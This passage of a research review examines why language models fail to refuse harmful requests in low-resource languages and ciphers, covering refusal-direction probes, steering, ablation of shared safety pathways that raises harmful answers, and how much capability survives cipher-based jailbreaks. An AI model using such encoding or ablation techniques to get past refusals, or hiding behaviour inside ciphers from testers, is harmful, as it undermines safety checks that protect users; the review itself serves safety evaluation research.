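If low scores cause the failures to refuse, raising them should increase refusals. When Aziz and colleagues added the direction in increasing doses, refusals of harmful requests rose, though they peaked at larger doses in low-resource languages. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding such a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. The result shows that the model can still refuse a request in Khmer, but not that it had recognised the harm.

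Their repair method is a better test because it has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A small classifier reads the activation, then adds the direction if the request looks harmful and removes it otherwise. The table gives the harm gap in percentage points, averaged over the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Unmodified | Classifier trained on high-resource languages | With 64 examples from the target language |
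|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

A classifier trained without any examples from low-resource languages considerably improved the harm gap for Qwen and Gemma, so their activations contained usable information that the models weren't acting on. For Llama, the classifier made the gap worse until it was trained on some examples from the target language.

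Low scores don't explain all the failures. In 68% of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had correctly flagged the request and the method had added the direction, but Qwen still didn't refuse. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found something similar in the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Adding the English direction cut compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Adding the direction more strongly might have reduced compliance further.

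### Harm or topic?

The harmful requests in these experiments came from sets such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The two groups differ in subject and phrasing as well as harm. A direction in the model's activations could therefore separate them based on words about crime, even if the model barely understood the requests.

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) avoided this by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure and length. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B in 18 languages. Probes still worked well in Hindi, Turkish and Swahili, but for Yoruba and Zulu they fell close to chance in the later layers. Aziz and colleagues measured Yoruba in earlier layers, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But some of the separation Aziz and colleagues found in Yoruba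 may have come from differences in topic.

Ifebi and colleagues also classified the failures and labelled most of them "mixed", meaning both the harm signal and the refusal signal were weak. They found no case in which a strong harm signal failed to produce refusal. This conflicts with a strict reading of Aziz and colleagues' title, but the dispute is partly about wording, because both groups found a harm signal that was present but weaker than in English. That weaker signal could be described as a poor representation, or as an adequate one that the model fails to act on.

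### A conflicting result from four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much of the English harm signal survives in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They subtracted the average activation for safe requests from the average for harmful ones, separately in English and in each other language. They then calculated

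retained share = (*r*_EN · *r*_L) / (*r*_EN · *r*_EN),

where *r*_EN is the English difference and *r*_L is the difference in the other language. For Swahili in Llama this is 4.73 / 17.32, or 27%. The table shows the results for literal translations, which native speakers had corrected.

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
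| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

A negative figure means that harmful requests scored lower than safe ones along the English direction. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Aziz and colleagues that harmful requests scored higher in Amharic and Swahili on Llama and Qwen2.5 models. The choice of layer might explain the difference for Llama. Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 and Aziz and colleagues used layer 10, while Wang and colleagues found that languages resembled each other most around layer 12. Layer choice can't easily explain the difference for Qwen, where the two groups used adjacent layers, 16 and 15. The groups also used different requests, and one took its direction from English alone.

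Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the concepts but don't connect them to refusal. Their main evidence that the models understand is that the difference between harmful and safe requests was nearly identical for literal translations and culturally adapted versions (cosines of 0.95 to 0.996). But both calculations subtract the same average for safe requests, which makes the results more similar whether or not the models understand the requests. A more persuasive example is Mistral's coherent Swahili answer to a harmful Swahili request, which shows that it understood what the user wanted. The study is correlational, and the models split Amharic into so many small tokens that this alone may have distorted the measurements.

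### Where Sarvam-30B loses the signal

Sarvam-30B is an open reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, tested it in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, on 100 harmful requests with matched harmless versions. In the middle layers, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages were nearly the same, with a cosine of about 0.90, but the difference between harmful and harmless requests was about 60% to 67% as large in the Indian languages as in English.

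They then took requests that the model had answered and added the harm direction at every step of its reply. The model refused 65% of the harmful requests (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%) but only 4% of the harmless ones. With a random direction of the same size, the refusal rate was about 13%. Since they added the same direction for harmful and harmless requests, the model must already have been treating the two differently. This is the best evidence that a model can detect harm in another language and still not refuse. However, Sarvam-30B was built for these languages and probably handles them far better than Qwen2.5-7B handles Khmer.

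The refusal forms in the last layers, along a direction almost at right angles to the harm direction. Kompella and Mahajan take this to mean that detecting harm and refusing are separate processes. But the angle alone is weak evidence for this. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the point of decision vary along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions, and argues that the models' structure makes such a separation likely anyway.

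The way the model routes text is a further clue. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. In the middle layers, the experts most associated with harm in English overlapped substantially with those in the Indian languages (0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1). By the last layer, the overlap was 0.03. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model. Kompella and Mahajan present it only as a candidate explanation for how refusal fails in one language and not another.

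### Pathways that languages share

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce refusals in English and nine other languages. They identified neurons that contribute to refusals, then linked those in neighbouring layers that were active together or affected each other. They call these links safety pathways. Some of the pathways in each language also appeared in English.

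Researchers tested the shared pathways by replacing their neurons' activity with its average on harmless requests. On translated AdvBench requests, this raised the rate of harmful answers from 31% to 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 92% in Qwen3-8B. Doing the same to an equal number of random pathways changed the rates by less than one percentage point. In Qwen3-8B, disabling all the pathways for a language led to 83% harmful answers, less than the 92% from disabling the shared ones, so the effects don't simply add up.

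The experiment shows that the model uses some of the same mechanisms to refuse requests in different languages. But Miao and colleagues chose the neurons because they help produce refusals, so the experiment can't show whether the model recognised the harm in the requests it answered. They argue that it did, because it could answer a general-knowledge question in the same language, but answering an easy question is poor evidence that it recognised the harm.

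### What a probe can establish

| Study | Models | Languages besides English | Did the researchers alter activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | 22, six of them low-resource | Yes |
| Oppong and colleagues | Mistral, Llama, Qwen2.5, AfriqueQwen (7–8B) | Twi, Hausa, Amharic, Swahili | No |
| Kompella and Mahajan | Sarvam-30B, partly Qwen3-30B-A3B | Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil, Malayalam | Yes |
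| Miao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | Nine, including Bengali, Swahili and Nepali | Yes |

All four groups argue that the models encode or understand more than their refusals suggest. The evidence for this is good for Sarvam-30B's Indian languages and reasonable for several languages in Gemma-2-9B. For Yoruba, Zulu, Hausa and Amharic, the measurements conflict or suggest that the harm signal is very weak or absent.

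A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two sets of requests, but not that the model uses this information or that it is about harm. An unsuccessful probe proves even less, because the information may lie along another direction or in another layer. If a probe trained on English fails on Hausa, the model might still represent harm in Hausa, but differently from harm in English. Altering the activations can show that a direction affects behaviour, if the researchers compare it with a random direction and also test harmless requests.

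### Ciphers and other formats

This evidence is mostly about natural languages and small open models. Outsiders can't run these experiments on closed models. Nobody has established whether the same explanation holds for ciphers, and Zhang and colleagues tried a probe-based explanation of their results on encoded requests but withdrew it.

The closest later evidence comes from Ifebi and colleagues, who also wrote translated requests in another alphabet. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse 99% of harmful requests written in Korean with Latin letters. They propose that the change of script destroys the harm signal before it can trigger refusal, but they plot probe results only for ordinary translations. They also count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the model misread the request. One result looks wrong, too. Yoruba already uses Latin letters, so converting it should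 change little, yet the attack success rate on Qwen fell from 75% to 0%.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the refusal direction to compare multiple-choice with open-ended questions in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. However, a multiple-choice question calls for much less information than an open-ended one, so treating the two formats differently could be reasonable.

Most of these studies measure activations at or near the end of the prompt. But a model that decodes an enciphered request while reasoning, as o1 did with rot-13, may not represent the harm until it has written out the decoded text, so researchers would have to measure during the reasoning as well. The model might still not refuse after writing out the request in plain language. For example, Sarvam-30B reasons mostly in English about requests in Indian languages, yet it still answers some harmful ones.

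## How much of a model's ability survives an unfamiliar encoding?

A negative result from a transformed input is informative only if the model could still have done the task in that form. The decoding check catches cases where the model can't read the input, but a model can read a question correctly and still answer it worse than it would have answered the plain version.

Transforming a model's input can lower its accuracy on ordinary tasks. Studies of attacks call this drop the "jailbreak tax", because an attacker who gets an answer through a cipher may get a worse one. In 2023, models lost almost all their accuracy under most ciphers. Strong models now lose little on short questions, but they can still lose a lot on problems that take many steps.

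### One procedure, 25 ciphers

A Caesar cipher, also called a shift cipher, moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so there are 25 versions. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. Any version can be decoded by moving each letter back by the size of the shift.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that language models would do better on the cipher shifts that people use most. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which shift they had used, gave them one worked example, and asked them to decode 100 ordinary English sentences.

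| Shift | CAT becomes | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DBU | 0% | 82% |
| 2 | ECV | 0% | 2% |
| 3 | FDW | 0% | 76% |
| 12 | OMF | 0% | under 3% |
| 13 | PNG | 21% | 51% |

GPT-4 scored below 3% on every shift except 1, 3 and 13, and GPT-3.5 could decode only a shift of 13. Those three shifts are the most common in C4, a large public collection of web text. Textbooks use a shift of 1 as the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 (rot-13) to hide spoilers. Both models correctly spelled more than 99% of 1,000 words in a separate test, so their low scores weren't caused by an inability to identify individual letters.

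Frequency doesn't fully explain the results, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had fewer forum posts and more explanations of ciphers than C4. In a 2024 version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, they added three models, and one of them, Claude 3, also decoded some of the rare shifts.

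### Likely sentences and wrong ones

Accuracy also depended on what the hidden sentence was. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was a jumble of words. The rule for decoding is identical in both cases. To explain the difference, McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate sentence fits the cipher text, and the second is how common that sentence is. A perfect decoder would give every wrong sentence a fit of zero, so the second factor wouldn't matter. An imperfect one might give the right sentence a fit of 0.6 and a similar wrong one 0.1. If the wrong sentence is 20 times as common, their relative scores are 0.6 and 2, so the decoder chooses the wrong one. In one case, GPT-4 wrote "changed" when it should have written that names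 were "chanted for security reasons".

When GPT-4 could barely decode a message, it often produced a famous quotation instead. For example, it decoded a sentence about a university professor, enciphered with a shift of 10, as "To be or not to be". In a safety test, a model that misreads a request this way may give a fluent, harmless reply to something nobody asked, so a decoding check has to compare the model's restated text with the original.

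### Decoding one letter at a time

McCoy and colleagues mostly asked for the answer straight away. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 write out each decoded letter before giving the word. GPT-4 had scored zero on most of the 25 shifts without this step, and with it averaged 32% across all 25. The researchers used seven-letter words, which let them separately vary how common the shift was, how probable the answer was, and how many steps the decoding took.

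All three affected accuracy. Decoding a letter shifted by *n* places takes min(*n*, 26 − *n*) steps, because a shift of 25 can be undone by moving one place forward instead of 25 back. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12 and recovered towards 25, as expected if every step carried a small risk of error. With a 1% risk per step, the model would correctly decode a seven-letter word with probability 0.99^28, or 75%, at a shift of 4, and 0.99^84, or 43%, at a shift of 12. Rot-13 takes the most steps, but accuracy jumped at that shift, which is strong evidence that GPT-4 had partly memorised it.

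The table shows how often GPT-4's letter-by-letter working was right and how often its final answer was right. Each column covers 100 words, and the improbable words are nonsense strings.

| | Shift 4, probable | Shift 4, improbable | Shift 13, probable | Shift 13, improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every letter of the working right | 26 | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| Final answer right | 53 | 8 | 70 | 26 |

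GPT-4's working was about equally good for probable and improbable words. The large differences arose when it combined the letters into an answer. It could correct a faulty string to the right common word, but it could also change a correct nonsense string into something more familiar. For rot-13, 55 of its 70 correct answers for probable words followed working that contained a mistake. A tester who checks only whether the model recovered an ordinary English request may therefore overestimate how well it reads passwords, names or code in the same cipher.

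When Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same task with numbers in place of letters, it was nearly perfect, so it could do the arithmetic. But it also needed to write the letters down. When they told it to think of each letter but print an asterisk, its accuracy fell back to about where it had been when it wrote out no steps. A tester who limits a model to a one-word reply may therefore be measuring the effect of that limit rather than how well the model handles the cipher.

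*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the hidden sentence was probable. On less probable sentences it was still better at 13, and its accuracy across shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer shift of 12, even where accuracy was the same, so part of the effect of an unfamiliar encoding appeared as extra computation instead of lower accuracy.

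### Working out the cipher from examples

In those tests the prompt named the cipher. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) made decryption harder by giving each model three pairs of plain and enciphered text, from which it had to infer the rule. The study tested 18 models on 2,358 problems, made by applying nine ciphers to 262 short passages. An answer counted only if every character was right. The table gives the scores of the three best models on five of the ciphers.

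| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | 83% | 60% | 73% |
| Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 75% | 79% | 59% |
| Text written backwards | 64% | 15% | 11% |
| Neighbouring characters swapped | 7% | 32% | 0.4% |
| Vigenère (shift varies with a keyword) | 2% | 7% | 0.4% |
| Average of all nine | 45% | 41% | 26% |

The models' profiles differ so much that no single ranking of ciphers by difficulty applies to all of them. The two reasoning models did surprisingly badly on text merely written backwards. Li and colleagues think such models overanalyse easy problems, though small slips in long passages may also have lowered their scores because the scoring was strict. o1 scored 34% on passages averaging 182 characters and 48% on passages averaging 70.

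Models also replaced words with synonyms, a sign that they had decoded part of the text and guessed the rest. Adding noise to 40 highly predictable passages made guessing harder, and Claude's score fell from 59% to 25%. Naming the cipher for the models raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 32 points but Claude's by only 5.

All of these models are now old. In *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits* (2026), models fully recovered between zero (Claude Haiku 5.5) and 94.2% (GPT-6 Sol) of layered-cipher texts. Decryption tests have also become harder. In *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), models attack real ciphers, and GPT-5.5 recovered one key by rewriting the cipher as a set of constraints for a solver program. A model that can run code could presumably undo a shift cipher without errors.

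Models are still limited in their ability to decode text when they know neither the key nor the language. In *Rashid* (2026), GPT-5.1 could not decipher text in an unidentified language encrypted with an unknown substitution cipher, and its attempts matched the original barely better than chance.

### Substituting whole words

Models can get some benefit from a consistent cipher without writing out the decoding. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the words in ordinary test items with unrelated ones. In the reversible version, every "school" might become "apple". In the irreversible version, each "school" became a different random word, so there was no rule to find. Both versions replaced the same words, so any difference in accuracy should come from the model picking up the rule.

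Llama-3.1-8B classified product reviews as positive or negative after seeing 20 labelled examples. It was right 72.3% of the time with the reversible cipher and 64.7% with the irreversible one. Across four small models and four datasets, accuracy was higher with the reversible cipher in 13 of 16 comparisons, by up to 9.5 percentage points. The advantage was about as large in a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

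However, a model could gain from the reversible cipher without recovering any of the original words. If "love" always becomes "today", then "today" will appear mostly in positive reviews, and the model can learn that link directly.

Fang and colleagues therefore examined Llama with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into a prediction of the next word. As the model saw more examples, its later layers came to rank the substitute above the original word in places where the original would have fitted. Random substitution produced no such trend. They call this evidence "promising, albeit weak". It suggests that the model had begun to track the substitution, but repetition could also explain the trend, because a word that keeps reappearing in a prompt becomes more likely for that reason alone, and no substitute recurs as regularly in the random version.

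### What the cost is on ordinary questions

When a cipher contains a hard question, a model has to decode the question and then answer it. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance five of Anthropic's Claude models lose across both steps. They put harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology, through 28 known attacks. Nineteen of these use ciphers, and the other nine rely on methods such as role play or injected instructions. Several of these nine add content, so they aren't transformations in the sense used here.

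For each model and set of questions, the researchers calculated

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy under the attack / plain accuracy).

The table compares the weakest model, Haiku 4.5, with the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort. The "altered" columns are averages over all 28 attacks.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5: plain | Haiku 4.5: altered | Haiku 4.5: loss | Opus 4.6: plain | Opus 4.6: altered | Opus 4.6: loss |
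|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |
| WMDP Bio (biology facts) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory methods) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step gene cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |
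| Average | | | 33.1% | | | 7.7% |

Most of Opus's loss comes from CloningScenarios. Without that set, its average loss would be about 3.5% rather than 7.7%. The CloningScenarios scores are consistent with a set of only 33 questions, where 97.0% would mean 32 correct answers. If the set is that small, the 7.7% average depends heavily on a few questions.

Without maximum thinking effort, Opus 4.6 lost about 11% on average, almost the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.5, so much of the final improvement came from longer thinking. On CloningScenarios, however, extra thinking increased the relative loss, because it raised plain accuracy from 75.8% to 97.0% but accuracy under attack only from 62.7% to 73.2%.

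Guessing makes the losses look smaller than they are. GPQA has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Counting only points above that level, Haiku's GPQA score fell from 39.6 to 14.1, a loss of 64% instead of 39%. The same adjustment raises the loss for Opus only from 6% to 8%. In Zhu and colleagues' worked example, the answer options are also in plain text after the encoded question. A model that can't read the question may still pick the most plausible option, so the loss would probably be larger if the options were in cipher or the model had to write its own answer.

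### Reading, reasoning and length

Zhu and colleagues looked at transcripts from three of the models and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy on GPQA (0.793, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Opus 4.5 decoded four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Some of that correlation may exist because stronger models are better at both decoding and science. Still, it fits the results for individual attacks, in which simple ciphers such as Base64 and Morse code barely reduced the stronger models' performance, while a few elaborate ones remained hard for every model.

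Once a model can read a cipher, the accuracy it loses seems to depend on how much reasoning the question needs. Zhu and colleagues estimated that need by comparing accuracy on the plain questions with and without reasoning first. Reasoning added 1 point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA. For the three strongest models, the question sets that needed more reasoning also tended to lose more accuracy under attack (a rank correlation of 0.90). Haiku showed no clear pattern, probably because it often failed before it could start reasoning. The researchers call the pattern suggestive because there are only five sets, which also differ in length and subject.

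Attacks that added more tokens to the prompt also did more damage (a rank correlation of 0.69), both among the ciphers and among the other attacks. The damage did not vary significantly with how surprising the text was, by a standard measure of how well a model predicts each token. That measure is a poor guide to how often a cipher appeared in the model's training data, because a rare cipher that turns each letter into a long string of repeated symbols produces text that is easy to predict but tedious to decode. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that GPT-4 could decode only common shifts.

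The prompt also affected the scores. For every attack and set of questions, the researchers tried ten prompts and kept the best score, and they did the same for the plain questions. No single prompt was best in more than about a fifth of cases. Opus 4.6 most often scored highest when told to decode the text first, and Haiku when simply asked for the answer. A tester who uses one fixed prompt should expect to measure a drop in score several points larger on most attacks, and might attribute the extra drop to the cipher.

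These figures come from one company's models, and other developers' models may lose more or less ability. Zhu and colleagues summarise earlier work on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found losses from near zero to more than 90%. The largest losses came from attacks in which another language model rewrites the request, and this can easily change the question itself.

### When the model has to stay in cipher

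A model normally has to read the cipher only once. In a preliminary test on longer research tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 decoded its instructions at the start and then did the rest of the work in plain language. When they told it to keep working in the altered form, its scores fell by an average of 40% across nine attacks. They fell by under 2% with rot-13 and by 61% with Morse code. The model also kept reverting to plain text, so one that stayed in cipher throughout might do worse.

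According to Zhu and colleagues, *All code, no thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025) had also found that models struggle to reason in a cipher even when they can translate it accurately.

### What a lower cost changes for testers

When a model loses less of its ability to an encoding, tests produce fewer false negatives, meaning they less often find nothing when the behaviour is there. Suppose a model would show a hidden ability on half of the inputs it decodes. If it decodes 20% of them, each input has a 10% chance of revealing the ability, and the chance that ten inputs all miss it is 0.9^10, or 35%. If it decodes 95%, that chance falls to about 0.2%. Testers can also use more ciphers, whereas in 2023 only three shift ciphers were usable with GPT-4.

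The averages don't guarantee this for any particular test. Claude Haiku 5.5 recovered none of the layered texts in 2026, and even Opus 4.6 lost a quarter of its accuracy on long cloning problems. A tester looking for a hidden programming skill, for example, needs to measure how much the encoding lowers performance on ordinary programming problems of similar length and difficulty, with the same prompt and thinking allowance.

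The way strong models preserve their ability may also make some transformations less revealing. Opus 4.6 does well on an enciphered task largely because it first translates the text into plain language. It then works with something very close to the plain input, so the training that shaped its behaviour on plain text can apply again, as when o1 decoded a rot-13 request and refused it. If a hidden behaviour appears only while the text is in cipher, a tester would have to catch it before the model translates the text, or keep the model from writing the translation down.

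## Does a lower score on disguised questions show that a model relied on memory?

Language models usually do worse when a tester replaces the names, symbols or spelling in questions, but the lower score alone doesn't show that they had memorised the answers. In one of the most careful studies, which used respelled linguistics puzzles, models also lost points on puzzles not yet published. In a study of planning problems, the best model solved only about 6% fewer tasks after the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string.

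### Four reasons for a lower score

Suppose a model is given some English sentences with their Welsh translations, then has to translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. It might have seen this puzzle and its answer during training, or it might already know Welsh. Respelling the Welsh would take away either advantage. But a model that worked out the answer from the examples could also do worse on the respelled version, because the strange words are hard to keep track of or because the respelling destroyed a pattern that solvers need.

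| Cause of the fall | How the model solved the original | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised item | It recalled the answer to this puzzle | Use puzzles published after the model's training |
| General knowledge | It already knew Welsh | Remove the example sentences and see whether it can still answer |
| Unfamiliar surface | It reasoned, but reasons less accurately with strange words | Give both versions to people who don't know the language |
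| Flawed disguise | It reasoned, but the new version is harder or has no solution | Ask experts to solve the new version |

Only recalling the test item itself counts as memorisation here. Knowing Welsh is a real ability, although a tester who wants to measure reasoning about unknown languages has good reason to exclude it.

### Changing only names and numbers

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues drew wide attention to this kind of test with *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned school maths problems into templates, filled in different names and numbers, and reported that models became less accurate. Researchers often cite the result as evidence that language models match patterns rather than reason.

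Two later papers criticise the method. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such small changes leave a question too similar to ones the model may have seen, so the test could miss some reliance on memory. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reasoning template never changes, so the test covers only new values in a fixed pattern. A new number also changes the right answer and may make the arithmetic harder, as when 7 × 8 becomes 67 × 48, so a model could lose accuracy without having memorised anything. The models in the 2024 study are also long out of date.

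### Respelling a language

Khouja and colleagues made a much larger change to 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a school competition in which solvers infer the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. For each problem, they worked out by hand which letters could be swapped without damaging the solution, then generated up to six respelled versions.

One problem shows why this needed experts. Turkish has a suffix that means "without", and its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word:

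| Form of the suffix | Last vowel of the word |
|---|---|
| -siz | e, i |
| -suz | o, u |
| -süz | ö, ü |
| -sız | a, ı |

So *ev* (house) becomes *evsiz* (homeless), and *tuz* (salt) becomes *tuzsuz* (unsalted). If the disguise swaps the pair e, i with the pair o, u and leaves the consonants alone, the words become *ov*, *ovsuz*, *tiz* and *tizsiz*. They no longer look Turkish, but they still follow the table. If the disguise turned e into o and i into ı, *evsiz* would become *ovsız*. The vowels in each Turkish pair are alike in both tongue position and lip shape, but o and ı are not, so a solver would lose the main clue to the rule.

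The researchers also kept loanwords and names that help solvers start on a problem. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked the disguised problems, though only a sample, and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them. Flawed disguises are therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall in scores.

Each model gets one score for the original problems and another for the disguised ones. An answer is correct only if it matches exactly, and every problem counts equally, however many parts it has. The best models scored about 0.59 on the originals. GPT-5 had the highest score on the disguised problems, with 0.48 overall, 0.81 on the easiest and 0.31 on the hardest. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

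GPT-5's score drops to 0.29 when each question is scored only on the disguised version it handled worst. Khouja and colleagues take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle, but occasional random slips would also lower a worst-case score considerably. A model with an independent 80% chance of solving each version would solve all six versions of a question only 26% of the time (0.8^6).

### Knowledge of the language or memory of the answer?

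To measure how well models could score without reasoning, Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to work out the answers. GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, but disguising them reduced this to 2%. The model correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh, for example, but the experiment can't show whether that answer came from knowledge of Welsh or memory of the puzzle.

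The differences between languages suggest that the models relied on knowledge of the languages. Respelling lowered scores by 0.59 on a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, and by 0.57 on an Italian one, but some respellings of a Navajo problem raised scores. At the two hardest levels, scores fell more for languages with more speakers. If strange spelling were the only cause, scores should fall about equally for Finnish and Navajo. Memorised answers wouldn't obviously produce this pattern either, because the Olympiad publishes its past problems in the same place whatever the language.

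The researchers also got hold of five problems from the 2025 competition before they appeared online.

| Model | Original | Disguised | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| o3-mini (high) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

None of these models could have stored the answers, yet their average score fell from 0.19 to 0.13. This is the study's best evidence that scores can fall without memorised items. However, five problems are too few to show that memory played no part in the results for the other 82. That would require enough unpublished problems to compare the fall in scores with the fall on published problems of the same difficulty.

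### How much is just strange spelling?

If unfamiliar spelling makes a puzzle harder for everyone, people should also score lower on the disguised versions. Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 people who spoke only English and randomly gave each of them the original or disguised version of one of six easy problems. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the disguised versions. The evidence for a difference is borderline, with a p-value of 0.041 on one test and 0.059 on another.

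The paper gives two different figures for how much models lost on the same six problems. In an appendix, the score falls from 27.8% to 15.0%, or 12.8 points. People lost 5.7 points, so if models find strange spelling as hard as people do, it would explain about 45% of that fall (5.7 / 12.8). In the main text, the fall is 8.6 points for all models and 5.8 for reasoning models. By these figures, reasoning models lost about as much as people did, and on these easy problems there may be nothing left for knowledge or memory to explain. The two sets of figures probably come from different groups of models.

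The human figure is uncertain as well. Random answers would have scored about 9%, so participants scored 12.5 points above chance on the original problems and 6.8 points above it on the disguised ones, a drop of nearly half. Those given disguised problems also seem to have spent less time on them, so some may have given up sooner. Two of the six languages, Umbrian and Ligurian, descend from Latin or are closely related to it, so the original spelling may have helped English speakers a little.

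On two problems, four models' average score on the disguised versions rose from 0.66 to 0.76 when the prompt included the team's solution steps. The models could evidently read the respelled text well enough to use the steps, and part of their difficulty had been finding the rule. But the steps might have helped just as much with the original spelling, so this result doesn't explain why scores differed between the two versions.

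Tokenisation, the way a model splits text into tokens, could also explain a lower score. A familiar Turkish word may take one or two tokens, while a respelled one may break into unhelpful fragments. Khouja and colleagues tested this with Aya-23-35B by making it read the foreign words one character at a time, or with a dash between every two characters.

| Treatment of the foreign words | Original | Disguised |
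|---|---|---|
| Normal tokens | 0.087 | 0.050 |
| Dashes between characters | 0.051 | 0.045 |
| One character per token | 0.053 | 0.035 |

They conclude that tokenisation alone doesn't explain the fall, since neither change improved the disguised score, but the results are less clear. With dashes, the difference between the original and disguised scores shrinks from 0.037 to 0.006, because the original score drops. The model's advantage on the originals apparently depended on familiar tokens. That would be expected if tokenisation mattered, but also if breaking up the words stopped the model from recognising the language. Aya also solved fewer than one question in ten under every condition, so the experiment provides little evidence about GPT-5.

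### Planning problems with renamed actions

A planning problem specifies a starting situation, a goal and a set of allowed actions, and the solver has to find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In a delivery problem, the actions might be to load a package, drive a lorry and unload the package. A conventional planning program uses only the formal rules and ignores the names of the actions, so it performs equally well if "drive" becomes a random string of letters.

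Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new planning tasks from eight families of problems, once with meaningful names and once with random strings in their place. A program checked every plan. They have since added Gemini 3.1 Pro to the models tested.

| Model or program | Solved, meaningful names | Solved, random names | Loss |
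|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Even GPT-4.1's fall from 20 solved tasks to none doesn't show memorisation, because the researchers had generated the tasks themselves, so the model can't have stored their solutions. It could barely plan even with helpful names, and losing them was apparently enough to make it fail every task. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved about the same number of tasks with meaningful names, but DeepSeek-R1 lost more than three times as large a share without them. A model's dependence on names is therefore not determined by its planning ability alone.

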